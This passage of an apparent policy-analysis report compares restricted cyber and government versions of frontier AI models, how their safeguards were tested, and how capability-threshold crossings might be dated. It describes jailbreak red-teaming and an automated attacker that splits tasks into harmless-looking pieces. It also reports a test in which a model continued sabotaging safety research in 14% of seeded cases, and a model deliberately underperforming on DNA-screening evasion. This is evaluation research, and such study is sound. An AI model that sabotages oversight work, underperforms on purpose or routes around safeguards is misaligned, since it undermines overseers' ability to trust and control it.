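Anthropic took a narrower approach at first. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic released no version to the public. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* put the first group at nearly 50 organisations, including Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia.

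In early June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including power and water companies, hospitals and telephone networks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave them access that Tuesday, but Engadget noted that each would first have to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The day of the invitation is the earliest likely date for access, and some partners may have waited longer. Anthropic declined to name the new participants, so it is hard to check when each gained access.

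On 9 June, Anthropic split its offering into Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. It described Mythos 5 as an upgrade that was comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, at less than half the price. The two Mythos models are therefore separate entries in an inventory, although the same partners used both.

Fable's cyber classifiers look for exploits and other steps in an attack, such as scouting a target and moving between machines inside a network. Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests. Axios reported that it lacks the reasoning ability to complete these high-risk requests, so fallback was meant to limit the help an attacker got even if the model replied. Another classifier looks for distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competing model.

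Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos 5. That figure covers all kinds of work, so the remaining few per cent could include most of what matters to someone testing network defences.

Security teams outside Glasswing could join the original Cyber Verification Program, which let vetted professionals use Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models with fewer interruptions from safeguards. Cycode, a software-security company that joined, said verification could allow dual-use work such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but not ransomware development or mass data theft. The program didn't include the stronger model that Glasswing partners had, so calling both groups "trusted users" would obscure how their access differed.

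### Data retention, suspension and return

The 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began with their release in June and applied whether customers bought access from Anthropic or through a cloud company. Anthropic said that it would not train models on the data, would log each time a person looked at it, and would delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

The change affected organisations that had arranged zero data retention. It did not affect users of the Free, Pro and Max plans, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. After the 30 days, anyone trying to date misuse may have little to examine unless Anthropic or the customer noticed something in time.

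Some large customers objected. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* introduced the replacement, customer-controlled storage that the company had developed with more than 100 customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explained that Anthropic's automated systems would still look for misuse but send any alerts to the customer. Detection would depend partly on whether the customer had enough staff to follow up alerts and whether those staff were willing to report a colleague.

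The June rule continued for non-enterprise subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

Anthropic also suspended Fable 5, the public version of the model, and Mythos 5, the restricted one, so outsiders did not have continuous access from 9 June. Even the Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for a time. The suspension had ended by early July, but the notices on Anthropic's launch page give neither its dates nor a reason.

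### Anthropic's three tiers since October

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with the older verification programme. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that all tiers of the new Cyber Verification Program would include Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and future models, with safeguards that depended on the tier.

Defense Access covers investigating incidents, analyzing malware and checking vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), those who might qualify include company and university security teams, smaller security firms, maintainers of open-source software and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Anthropic aimed to answer applications within a few days.

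Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and simulated attacks, and only organisations can apply. It still blocks actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, aircraft operating systems and the networks banks use to transfer money. Anthropic reviews these applicants with the US government. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier and did not need new approval for the models they already used.

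The tiers differ greatly in how much they block. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reported that in Anthropic's test of Opus 5.5 on multi-stage cyber operations, safeguards blocked all 50 attempts without verification, 46 under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access. A user who truthfully claims verified access to Mythos could still have a version that blocks most work of this kind.

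The name "Mythos" no longer identifies which safeguards a security team's model has. In June, a team with Mythos 5 had a model with its cyber safeguards lifted, but in October a team with Mythos 5.1 might have any of three sets of safeguards. Anthropic later added Mythos 5.2 to every tier, so a tier's name does not identify the model either.

Customers of some third-party coding tools can also join the programme, but Anthropic does not offer Specialized Access through such tools. The programme normally requires data retention. During the wait for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, however, organisations already approved to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 with zero data retention could keep that arrangement when they joined, so some users could have relaxed cyber safeguards without Anthropic retaining their data.

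### Government versions

A government may use the same product as a bank, or a model made for government use. Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers, in June 2025. FedScoop's *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers* reported that some agencies already had them. Anthropic said the models refuse less when handling classified material, understand intelligence and defence documents better, and are better at certain languages.

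A model that refuses less often on classified documents may still refuse just as often on weapons or hacking. It might decline to summarise a secret report because of its markings, and correcting that would help an analyst without lifting any biological or cyber safeguard. Better interpretation of cybersecurity data is a change in ability, so it could affect whether a model reaches a capability threshold even if the model refused exactly as before. The description of Claude Gov is too general to show how strict or permissive it is.

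OpenAI had released ChatGPT Gov earlier in 2025, and the Space Force and the Air Force Research Laboratory were its first customers. FedScoop described it as a specialised version of the chatbot, but that description alone does not show whether it refused different requests from the standard version.

The government version of a program can permit a narrower range of uses, as OpenAI's Government Trusted Access for Cyber does. The contract allows lawful defensive work for an approved government mission, government systems or infrastructure that a government has validated as protected. It forbids offensive operations, sabotage and data theft. Contractors may use this access only for the approved government work, not to secure their own companies. The terms do not specify which model or filters a government receives, so it is unclear from them whether the system would refuse forbidden work.

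When a model runs on a closed network, such as a classified one, the developer's staff may lack clearance to access the network or read its records. Refusal training would still work, since it is part of the weights, and so would any classifier installed with the model, but the developer might never learn what the classifier had blocked or missed. A lack of reported misuse on such a network would therefore be weak evidence that nobody had used a dangerous capability.

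The dispute between Anthropic and the US government does not show which safeguards a government version had. ETV Bharat's June report, from the news agency AFP, mentions a legal dispute and says that the government eventually tested Mythos over security concerns, but it does not describe the model's configuration. A developer could agree on permitted uses while leaving every refusal in place, or relax refusals without changing the contract.

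Governments may also receive models before customers do. The same report said that Google, Microsoft and xAI had made deals in early May to have their most powerful models reviewed for safety before sale. In such a review, an outside organisation gets access to a model as a tester, possibly with safeguards that no customer will ever have. A claim about when "the government had access" should make clear whether the access was for evaluation or operational use.

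Anthropic invited ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, to join Glasswing. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on 17 November 2026, that NATO's communications agency had access to advanced cybersecurity models and that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text, in a month. That is heavy use, but the figure doesn't show how permissive the models were, and "advanced cybersecurity models" could refer to either Daybreak tier.

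### The case for letting defenders go first

Specialists in AI and cybersecurity call the deliberate use of access rules to favour defenders "differential access". They argue that if a developer refuses dangerous cyber work for everyone, attackers can end up with tools that defenders lack. Attackers may be able to use freely downloadable models that are slightly less capable than the best ones, or they may steal a better model. A powerful state may build its own.

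A developer should therefore consider what defenders would gain from a capability as well as how criminals might misuse it. It can give everyone access to modest capabilities and encourage defenders to use them. For riskier ones, it can vet users and monitor their work. It should limit the most dangerous capabilities to a few defenders who protect important systems and can keep the model secure. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tiers follow roughly this pattern.

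The benefit of these programs depends on how long attackers would need to obtain a similar model. If they would need a year, defenders could use that time to find and repair flaws. If they would need only a few weeks, strict vetting may slow down many defenders while delaying attackers only briefly. The benefit also depends on defenders making the repairs, because a list of newly found flaws becomes dangerous if somebody steals it before the owners fix them.

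Glasswing gives some evidence that early access helps. Its partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. The figure comes from a survey of only some partners, who classified their findings in different ways, and Anthropic thinks the true number is much higher. Without a comparison with what the same teams would have found using older tools, it is unclear how much of the work was due to Mythos.

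The main objection is that restricting access excludes smaller defenders. A developer choosing organisations that are important and already secure will tend to choose large ones, as Anthropic did with Glasswing's first partners. A school or small hospital may be easier to attack and have nobody with time to apply. OpenAI wrote in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but five months later it reserved Astra's strongest cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

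Supporters of differential access can reply that small organisations benefit when a large supplier fixes software they use. Most of the organisations added to Glasswing in June run software that millions of others depend on. But small organisations must still install the fix, and the supplier cannot correct their weak passwords or badly configured servers. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in June, when it said that vulnerability reports alone do not protect anyone.

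Both companies have since made access easier for smaller defenders. In September, OpenAI announced *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and technical support for people protecting essential services. Anthropic opened Defense Access to individual researchers and smaller firms. The objection now seems weaker for everyday defensive work than for offensive testing, since independent researchers still cannot get Red Team Access. Money and training should help a hospital that wants to use these tools, but it will still need someone to act on the results.

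### Cyber and government configurations by safeguard

The table lists the main versions for security teams and governments, and the public versions of Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. As in the biology table, each date is when the version was announced or described, unless stated otherwise.

| Configuration | Developer | Permitted users | Cyber safeguards | What stays on | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
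| ChatGPT Gov | OpenAI | US government customers | Unclear | Unclear | Early 2025 |
| Claude Gov | Anthropic | US national security customers | Fewer refusals on classified material; effect on cyber requests unclear | Unclear | June 2025 |
| First Trusted Access for Cyber | OpenAI | Verified individuals and invited organisations | Fewer obstacles to dual-use work | Usage policies; ban on malware and unauthorised testing | February 2026 |
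| GPT-5.4-Cyber | OpenAI | Customers in the highest tiers | Fewer refusals, with added cyber training | Possible limits on use without data retention | April 2026 |
| Mythos Preview in Glasswing | Anthropic | Nearly 50 partners; about 150 more invited in June | Not specified; no public version | Partners' security requirements | April 2026 |
| Original Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic | Vetted security professionals | Dual-use work allowed on Opus and Sonnet | Blocks on prohibited uses; data retention | Around April 2026 |
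| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | OpenAI | Vetted defenders | Fewer refusals from classifiers | Blocks on credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third parties | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber preview | OpenAI | Defenders of critical infrastructure | Most permissive GPT-5.5 version | Stronger verification; misuse monitoring | May 2026 |
| Fable 5 at launch | Anthropic | General public | Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 | Biology safeguards; 30-day data retention | June 2026 |
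| Mythos 5 in Glasswing | Anthropic | Organisations with Mythos Preview | Cyber safeguards lifted | Biology safeguards; 30-day data retention | June 2026; later suspended and restored |
| Daybreak Blue with GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Approved individuals and organisations | Outer filters removed | Trained refusals; monitoring | August 2026 |
| Daybreak Red with GPT-5.6-Cyber | OpenAI | Approved users doing advanced security work | Far fewer trained refusals, with added cyber training | Monitoring; limits on approved uses | August 2026 |
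| Public GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Paying ChatGPT customers and developers | Exploit creation blocked; stricter refusals for high-risk accounts | Monitoring of tool use | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra for alpha testers | OpenAI | A small group of testers | Advanced cyber work allowed | Not fully specified | September 2026 |
| Defense Access | Anthropic | Verified security teams and individual researchers | Defensive work allowed | Blocks on most offensive work; data retention with some exceptions | October 2026 |
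| Red Team Access | Anthropic | Verified organisations | Authorised penetration testing allowed | Blocks on ransomware deployment and testing of high-risk safety systems | October 2026 |
| Specialized Access | Anthropic | Organisations reviewed with the US government, including Glasswing members | Fewest cyber blocks | Usage policy; data retention with some exceptions | October 2026 |
| Government Trusted Access for Cyber | OpenAI | Approved government users and contractors | Not specified | Contractual ban on offensive operations | Not stated |

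## Finding out which version an evaluation tested

Developers and outside evaluators often test a version of a model that no customer can use. They may switch off the classifiers, test a copy saved before training ended, or give the model more time and tools than an ordinary subscriber would. Anyone who wants to apply the result to a configuration in the tables above has to work out which version was tested, usually from the developer's system card or the evaluator's account.

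### How to read a test report

A reader can identify the tested version in six steps:

1. Identify the underlying model and, if possible, the snapshot, which is a copy saved at a particular point in training.
2. Find out whether the model still had its refusal training and whether the classifiers were on. Testers can change one without the other.
3. If the classifiers were on, check whether they blocked flagged requests or passed them to another model.
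4. Note the tools, time and computation that the testers allowed.
5. Find out who ran the test and what access the developer gave them.
6. Pick the released configuration that comes closest, and write down how it still differs from the tested one.

A system card's opening statement about which version was tested is only a default. In the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that its tests used the final snapshots unless it specified otherwise, and it often specified otherwise for biology. The automated tests on known biological weapons used an earlier helpful-only version. Specialists also used that version for red-teaming (trying to get dangerous help from the model) and for uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's work. Anthropic did not compare this version directly with the final Mythos 5, but expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar.

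Even a helpful-only version can underperform. Anthropic's researchers reviewed suspicious transcripts and found six in which the helpful-only model considered refusing before doing the task. In two others, it reasoned that it should not try too hard to evade the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have changed its conclusions much, but a low score from a helpful-only version may slightly understate what the weights can do.

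The time, tokens and feedback a model gets can affect its results as much as its safeguards do. In a test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic gave each model two hours of tool use and up to one million tokens. In a second condition, each model got 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from earlier attempts, and Mythos 5 did better on most measures. A laboratory that keeps good records of its failures might similarly get better results from the model than a first attempt suggests.

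An outside evaluator may have more or less access than a customer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested early snapshots of Mythos 5, and for one study it used non-public access to the probabilities behind the model's choice of words. Contestants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which offered rewards for getting past the safeguards, could not use the ordinary programming interface. One evaluator can also test several configurations of the same model, as SecureBio did with variants of GPT-6.2 Astra.

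The public product may differ between the app and the programming interface. Fable 5 gave harmless responses to 96.94% of harmful requests through the interface, and to 98.51% with a near-final version of the standing instructions that the Claude app adds. Anthropic described these results as a snapshot from early June because it updates the instructions and classifiers separately from the model.

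Checking for corrections also helps. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. Someone who copied a score from the first edition could have assigned it to the wrong configuration.

### When the settings are missing

If a report does not give the safeguard settings, a high score is more informative than a low one, because safeguards can hide an ability but do not normally create one. A low score could come from refusals, a weak model, poor tools or too little time.

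| Safeguards during the test | What a high score supports | What a low score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Off | The weights have the ability, though public users may be unable to reach it | The weights may lack the ability, if the testers gave the model enough tools and time |
| On | Users of that configuration can reach the ability under similar conditions | Ordinary requests to that configuration bring little help; the weights may still have the ability |
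| Not stated | The weights probably have the ability; who can reach it is unknown | Very little about either the weights or any product |

Fallback complicates the middle row, because a second model may have produced some of the answers.

Anthropic reported a score of 84–93% for Mythos 5 on ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding programs from their compiled form. It reported none for Fable 5, because that model's cyber classifiers block this kind of task. Fable 5's score should be recorded as missing rather than as zero or as the Mythos 5 score, even though the two models share weights.

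### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on cyber tasks

Anthropic reported at launch that its classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyber tests. In the same announcement, it said that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. The first result comes from tests full of hacking tasks, and the second from everything that customers did with the product. The rate of intervention in Anthropic's other tests also depended heavily on the work:

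| Work given to Fable 5 | How often the classifiers intervened |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Fewer than 5% of sessions |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test | 20.9% of trials |
| Attempts by a helpful-only model to elicit misuse | More than half of conversations |
| ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits | 407 of 410 attempts |

Suppose that 1% of sessions involved hacking, and the classifiers flagged all of those and 3% of the rest. They would flag 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 3%, or about 4%, of all sessions. Fable 5 would then be useless for hacking, at least to someone who asked openly, but nearly all customers would notice nothing.

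For the cyber tests at launch, Anthropic ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests. The closest released configuration is the API with its default settings, because the app falls back to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic also noted that the tests involved no attempt to evade the safeguards, so they show what happens when someone simply asks for help with an attack.

ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and divides the route to a working attack into 16 steps. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with the safeguards off, gained full control of the program in more than half of these cases. Fable 5's classifiers intervened after an average of 27 of a possible 300 turns, so the model could do some preparatory work before they detected the task.

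Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no more help on cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, and therefore published no other cyber scores for it. How much an attacker loses through the fallback varies a great deal from test to test:

| Test | Measure | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets where the model found a flaw and could at least write to memory | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
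| ExploitBench | Average share of steps achieved | 78% | 69% | 40% |
| Firefox 147 | Attempts that produced a full working exploit | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |

The fallback model is nearly as good as Mythos 5 on CyberGym, but on the Firefox test it usually completes only part of the exploit. The Firefox test omitted some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox that confines a compromised page, so the 88.4% success rate doesn't apply to an ordinary user's browser.

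The released version closest to the Mythos 5 tested here is the one Glasswing partners received in June, because both had the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic wrote that the results reflect what those partners could access. The partners' version still had biology safeguards, but these should rarely affect an attack on a web browser.

Anthropic's classifiers also affected some legitimate work. On Terminal-Bench, a test of practical command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. When the classifiers flagged a Fable trial, Opus 4.8 finished it. If the flagged trials had been typical and Opus had handled them from the start, Fable should have scored about 86.9%. The flagged tasks may have been unusually hard for Opus, or the handover may have caused problems, though chance could also explain part of the gap. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing software,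 the two configurations scored almost the same, with 80.3% for Mythos 5 and 80% for Fable 5.

The results for Fable 5 do not automatically apply to its successor, Fable 5.1, which Anthropic allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, even for members of the public. Anthropic also used Mythos 5.1 in Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests repairs, and offered the product to every customer on its enterprise plan. Like the customers of OpenAI's security partners, these customers benefit from a restricted model without direct access to it.

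### Tests that try to get past the safeguards

A determined attacker would keep trying after the first refusal. One outside partner of Anthropic tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers to single cyber requests. AISI wrote its own attack and got answers to single requests within a few hours. After about two more days, the attack sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task, but AISI could not reliably make the model complete a long one.

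The difference is unsurprising, since a developer can train its classifiers on jailbreaks that are already public. AISI cautioned that its results were interim and that the time it needed did not measure how Fable 5's safeguards compared with those of other models.

Some of the evidence about Fable 5's safeguards comes from a different model. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said that over 1,000 hours of testing in a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most or all requests in an area. The system card gives the same number of hours for a public contest in which people attacked Opus 4.8, protected by similar safeguards. They made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. In a smaller private contest, people attacked Fable 5 itself, and none of their 2,000 submissions succeeded.

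Opus 4.8 was a reasonable stand-in because it had the same classifier. But one part of the system reads a model's internal activity, and Anthropic had to train that part separately for each model, so a weakness in Fable 5's version might not have appeared in the public contest.

Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7. It could break a task into harmless-looking pieces and start again when the safeguards blocked it. Three models were tested with their default safeguards on a set of mostly simple cyber tasks. With the attacker's help, Opus 4.7 completed 73% of the tasks, Opus 4.8 completed 57% and Fable 5 completed 5%. This order is the reverse of the models' ranking by ability, in which Fable 5 comes first.

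### Biology tests with and without filters

Anthropic's 2025 tests are now mainly of historical interest, because both the models and the filters have changed. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives results for classifiers that Anthropic tested shortly before release. The classifiers blocked the question or the model's answer for 64.6% of the items in WMDP, a set of questions meant to stand in for hazardous knowledge, and for 72.3% of the items in VCT, a virology test that includes images.

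The two tests exclude the most dangerous questions by design, so Anthropic did not expect or want to block everything in them. These figures therefore do not mean that a third of questions about biological weapons got through. The same classifiers blocked every item from an internal trial about planning an attack.

Anthropic also compared answers that people obtained by getting past the classifiers with answers from a helpful-only version. In a public contest about chemical weapons, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four did on all eight. Graders gave points for correct technical details. The contestants' answers earned fewer points on average than the helpful-only ones on seven of the eight questions, and about 31% fewer overall. The contestants may have been able to get better answers, since they tended to move on as soon as one passed. The contest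 also used earlier classifiers than the ones Anthropic released.

A small trial had a similar result. Anthropic divided 24 people with scientific or technical training, but no experience in biology, into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. One group had only the internet, another had a helpful-only model, and the third had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied a known jailbreak to it. The helpful-only group wrote significantly better plans than either of the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, although Anthropic gave the jailbreak group an extra day because of technical problems.

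The trial shows why a helpful-only result can greatly overstate what someone could get from the public version, even if they could get past its filters. It had only eight people in each group and tested a single jailbreak, so it cannot show that jailbreaks in general are useless. Vetted organisations whose exemptions removed the classifiers would have been closer to the helpful-only group, but their model still had its trained refusals.

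By 2026 the models were much stronger. On VCT, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 scored 56%, compared with an average of 22.1% for human experts. The 56% is the share of correct answers, so it isn't comparable with the 72.3% from 2025, which is the share of items blocked. In a harder test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and pass DNA suppliers' checks. Anthropic found that it produced workable designs for two of ten viruses on at least one screening method.

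Opus 4.8, which handled most of Fable 5's biology requests at launch, scored 47% on VCT, so users whose requests fell back to it still had a model that could answer some virology questions. The score does not show how many of those answers Opus's own public filters would have allowed.

The strongest sign that Mythos 5 might be near the CB-2 threshold came from an exercise with a beneficial purpose, in which refusals were not a problem. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI models, used the final Mythos 5 to plan how to protect rice against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. The teams finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

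Every team had the model, so the time saved is the graders' estimate, not a measured difference. Anthropic also could not check in a laboratory whether the designs would work. In another trial, five teams used the helpful-only version to plan a biological attack, and none produced a plan without critical gaps.

The exercise on rice most closely matches the biology version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic planned in June. It is less informative about the version of Mythos 5.1 that laboratories later received, which still had some biology safeguards.

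### What specialised training adds

A name that suggests expertise is no guarantee of a large gain in ability. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* compares an updated version of its life-science model with GPT-5.5, the general model whose coding and tool-use abilities it shares:

| OpenAI benchmark | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 | Tokens saved by GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench, on drug chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% | 7.2% |
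| GeneBench, on analysing genetic data | 21.6% | 20.4% | 31% |
| LabWorkBench, on laboratory protocols | 63.2% | 55.8% | 5.3% |

The gain on GeneBench is only 1.2 percentage points, though a customer might care more about doing the work with 31% fewer tokens. The improvement on laboratory protocols is larger and may be the most useful to someone whose experiment has failed. OpenAI designed the benchmarks and doesn't report margins of error or how often either model refused. A small part of the gap could come from chance or from fewer refusals.

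The later comparison, between GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra, had a larger gap of 15 points, even though those two products have the same weights. The two comparisons used different tests, so the gaps are not directly comparable. But a reader who knew only the product names might have expected specialised training to make a much bigger difference than access rules.

None of the three benchmarks measures help with weapons. The place to look for that is the section on biological and chemical risks in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). When a developer trains a general model further to make a specialised version, risk tests of that version are better evidence about it than tests of the general model.

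### Ability and unprompted behaviour

AISI has tested what Mythos models can do when told to attack a computer network, and what they do when nobody asks for anything harmful. It runs the first kind of test on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. Anthropic published AISI's summary for Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview in the June system card.

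In a simulated company network, both models completed the attack in six of ten attempts. Mythos Preview also completed three of ten attempts in a simulated industrial control system, but Mythos 5 completed none. No model finished a third range, a company network with some basic defences, though the best attempts reached step 21 of 23. AISI concluded that both models could attack small, weakly protected company networks once they were inside.

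AISI's summary does not give the safeguard settings. Anthropic introduced its cyber results by saying they came from Mythos 5 with safeguards off, and AISI's tests appear under that statement. The settings for Mythos Preview are less clear. Its successes show that it had the ability, but its failures might be due to safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

AISI gave the model a target and a place to start, so these tests measured whether it could attack a network, not whether it would do so on its own initiative. The ranges had no human defenders, and AISI thought the models would probably have done better with a larger token budget.

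For the second purpose, AISI gave the models ordinary work in AI safety research and watched for sabotage. Mythos 5 did not sabotage the research unprompted. AISI then inserted earlier steps in which the model appeared to have already started sabotaging the research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14% of these cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview. The 14% depends on a situation AISI created, which the model might never encounter in normal use.

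A reader can draw the wrong conclusion by confusing tests that instruct a model to attack with tests of its unprompted behaviour. A capable model may do no harm until it is given firm instructions, and still be very useful to a criminal. When a capability threshold is about helping a threat actor, the tests with instructions are the relevant ones. Unprompted behaviour matters more for the risk that a model acts against its users or developer.

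Cyber ranges and written plans don't show whether a beginner could do the physical work in a biology laboratory. Hong and colleagues studied this in a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices, published in February 2026. To apply the result to a vetted version, we need to know which safeguards the novices faced. If they used public products, refusals might explain a small benefit, and a version with fewer safeguards could have helped them more. A small benefit with the safeguards off would suggest that a vetted version of the same model wouldn't help novices much either.

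Even then, the result would apply to novices. But the people developers approve for biology programmes are mostly trained scientists, and Anthropic found in its chemistry tests that Mythos 5 gave more help to users with more expertise.

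## Choosing the version that dates the crossing

A test shows what one version of a model could do on the day of the test. To date the crossing from that result, someone has to decide which version counts. The natural place to look is the text that defines the capability threshold, but few of these texts deal with different versions directly. Developers wrote them mainly to decide when they needed stronger protections.

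### What the threshold texts measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect on 14 May 2025, separated the assessment of a model's abilities from that of its safeguards. The company first determined whether a model might have reached a threshold. For this, staff had to test "models without safety mechanisms", because attackers might get past the refusals or steal the weights. They also had to allow for the tools, extra training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. A model could therefore have reached the threshold even if its public version refused every dangerous request.

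Anthropic then had to show that its safeguards were good enough. For systems open to everyone, attackers had to be highly unlikely to get consistent, seriously dangerous help. Trusted users could have a version with reduced safeguards if other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and stored logs, gave "equivalent levels of assurance". In an earlier plan from October 2024, which is still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) had already described vetting as a "compensating control" for partners who needed different safeguards.

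The equivalence clause affects how to date a crossing. If the other controls are as good as the filters they replace, the first vetted user adds no more danger than a member of the public with the filters on, and there is little reason to date a crossing from that user. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the controls are that good. In the published version of its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic described its vetting of exempted users and judged it unlikely that an attacker would exploit an exemption, but it gave no measurement comparing the two kinds of protection.

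Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, lists exemptions for trusted users among the company's protections and commits the company to keeping those protections at least as strong as before. It does not repeat the wording about equivalent assurance. Its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers "AI systems with the ability" to help people with basic technical backgrounds. A reader could take "systems" to include the filters, in which case a well-filtered product would fall below the threshold. But the threshold for new weapons is about what a team could do "using the model", so the choice of "systems" probably means little.

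Another threshold in the same policy is better evidence. It covers the risk that an AI system might sabotage the organisation using it, and it applies only to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A model that nobody uses can't meet those conditions. Anthropic made use a condition of this threshold but not of the two for chemical and biological weapons, which suggests that a model can cross a biological threshold before it is released.

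OpenAI addresses the two questions in separate documents. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Capabilities Report assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report guides the decision to deploy it. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level. For a model that reaches Critical while under development, it also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". This requirement makes sense only if a model can cross a threshold before its release.

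Vetting users counts as a safeguard. OpenAI can defend a limited release by arguing for trust-based access, the claim that the people who get the model will not use it for the severe harm in question. That claim can justify giving the model to a small group, but it doesn't change whether the model has crossed the capability threshold. OpenAI was still making this distinction on 18 November 2026, when it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it checks whether its protections are sufficient for a model's "capabilities and access" during research, internal use and external release.

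Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends more on the harm that results. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes it from the September 2025 version of the company's framework. A model reaches the threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The expected harm depends partly on who has the model and what it refuses. As Anterola and colleagues point out, the same ability could therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold and not yet meet Google DeepMind's. On a literal reading, releasing a model more widely could bring Google DeepMind's crossing date forward.

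The law does not settle which version counts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) explains that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. Both sets of rules refer to documents that the companies write. This may be because the companies' documents came first. GovAI, a research organisation, describes such frameworks in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

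SB 53 sets the level of catastrophic harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage. This describes an outcome, not a model's ability or version. The law also covers internal deployments, so a developer's duties can begin before any outsider has the model. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues found it legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a framework is vague about when a model crosses a threshold, the date the developer's duties began is also unclear.

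Company frameworks are often vague. Stelling and colleagues graded those of 12 companies, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The companies often used words such as "severe" without giving a condition an outsider could measure.

Developers also revise these texts. Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In 2025, its upper threshold for these weapons had covered state programmes with moderate resources. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising its framework after GPT-6 Astra came close to the Critical level. The same model, with unchanged weights, can cross a threshold under one edition but not another, so a crossing date has to be given with the edition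 used.

### Five dating rules

A dating rule fixes which configuration, in whose hands, gives the crossing date. There are at least five plausible ones:

1. The helpful-only rule gives the day on which the developer first has a helpful-only version that meets the threshold.
2. The first-outside-user rule gives the day on which someone outside the developer first uses a version with the relevant safeguards lifted.
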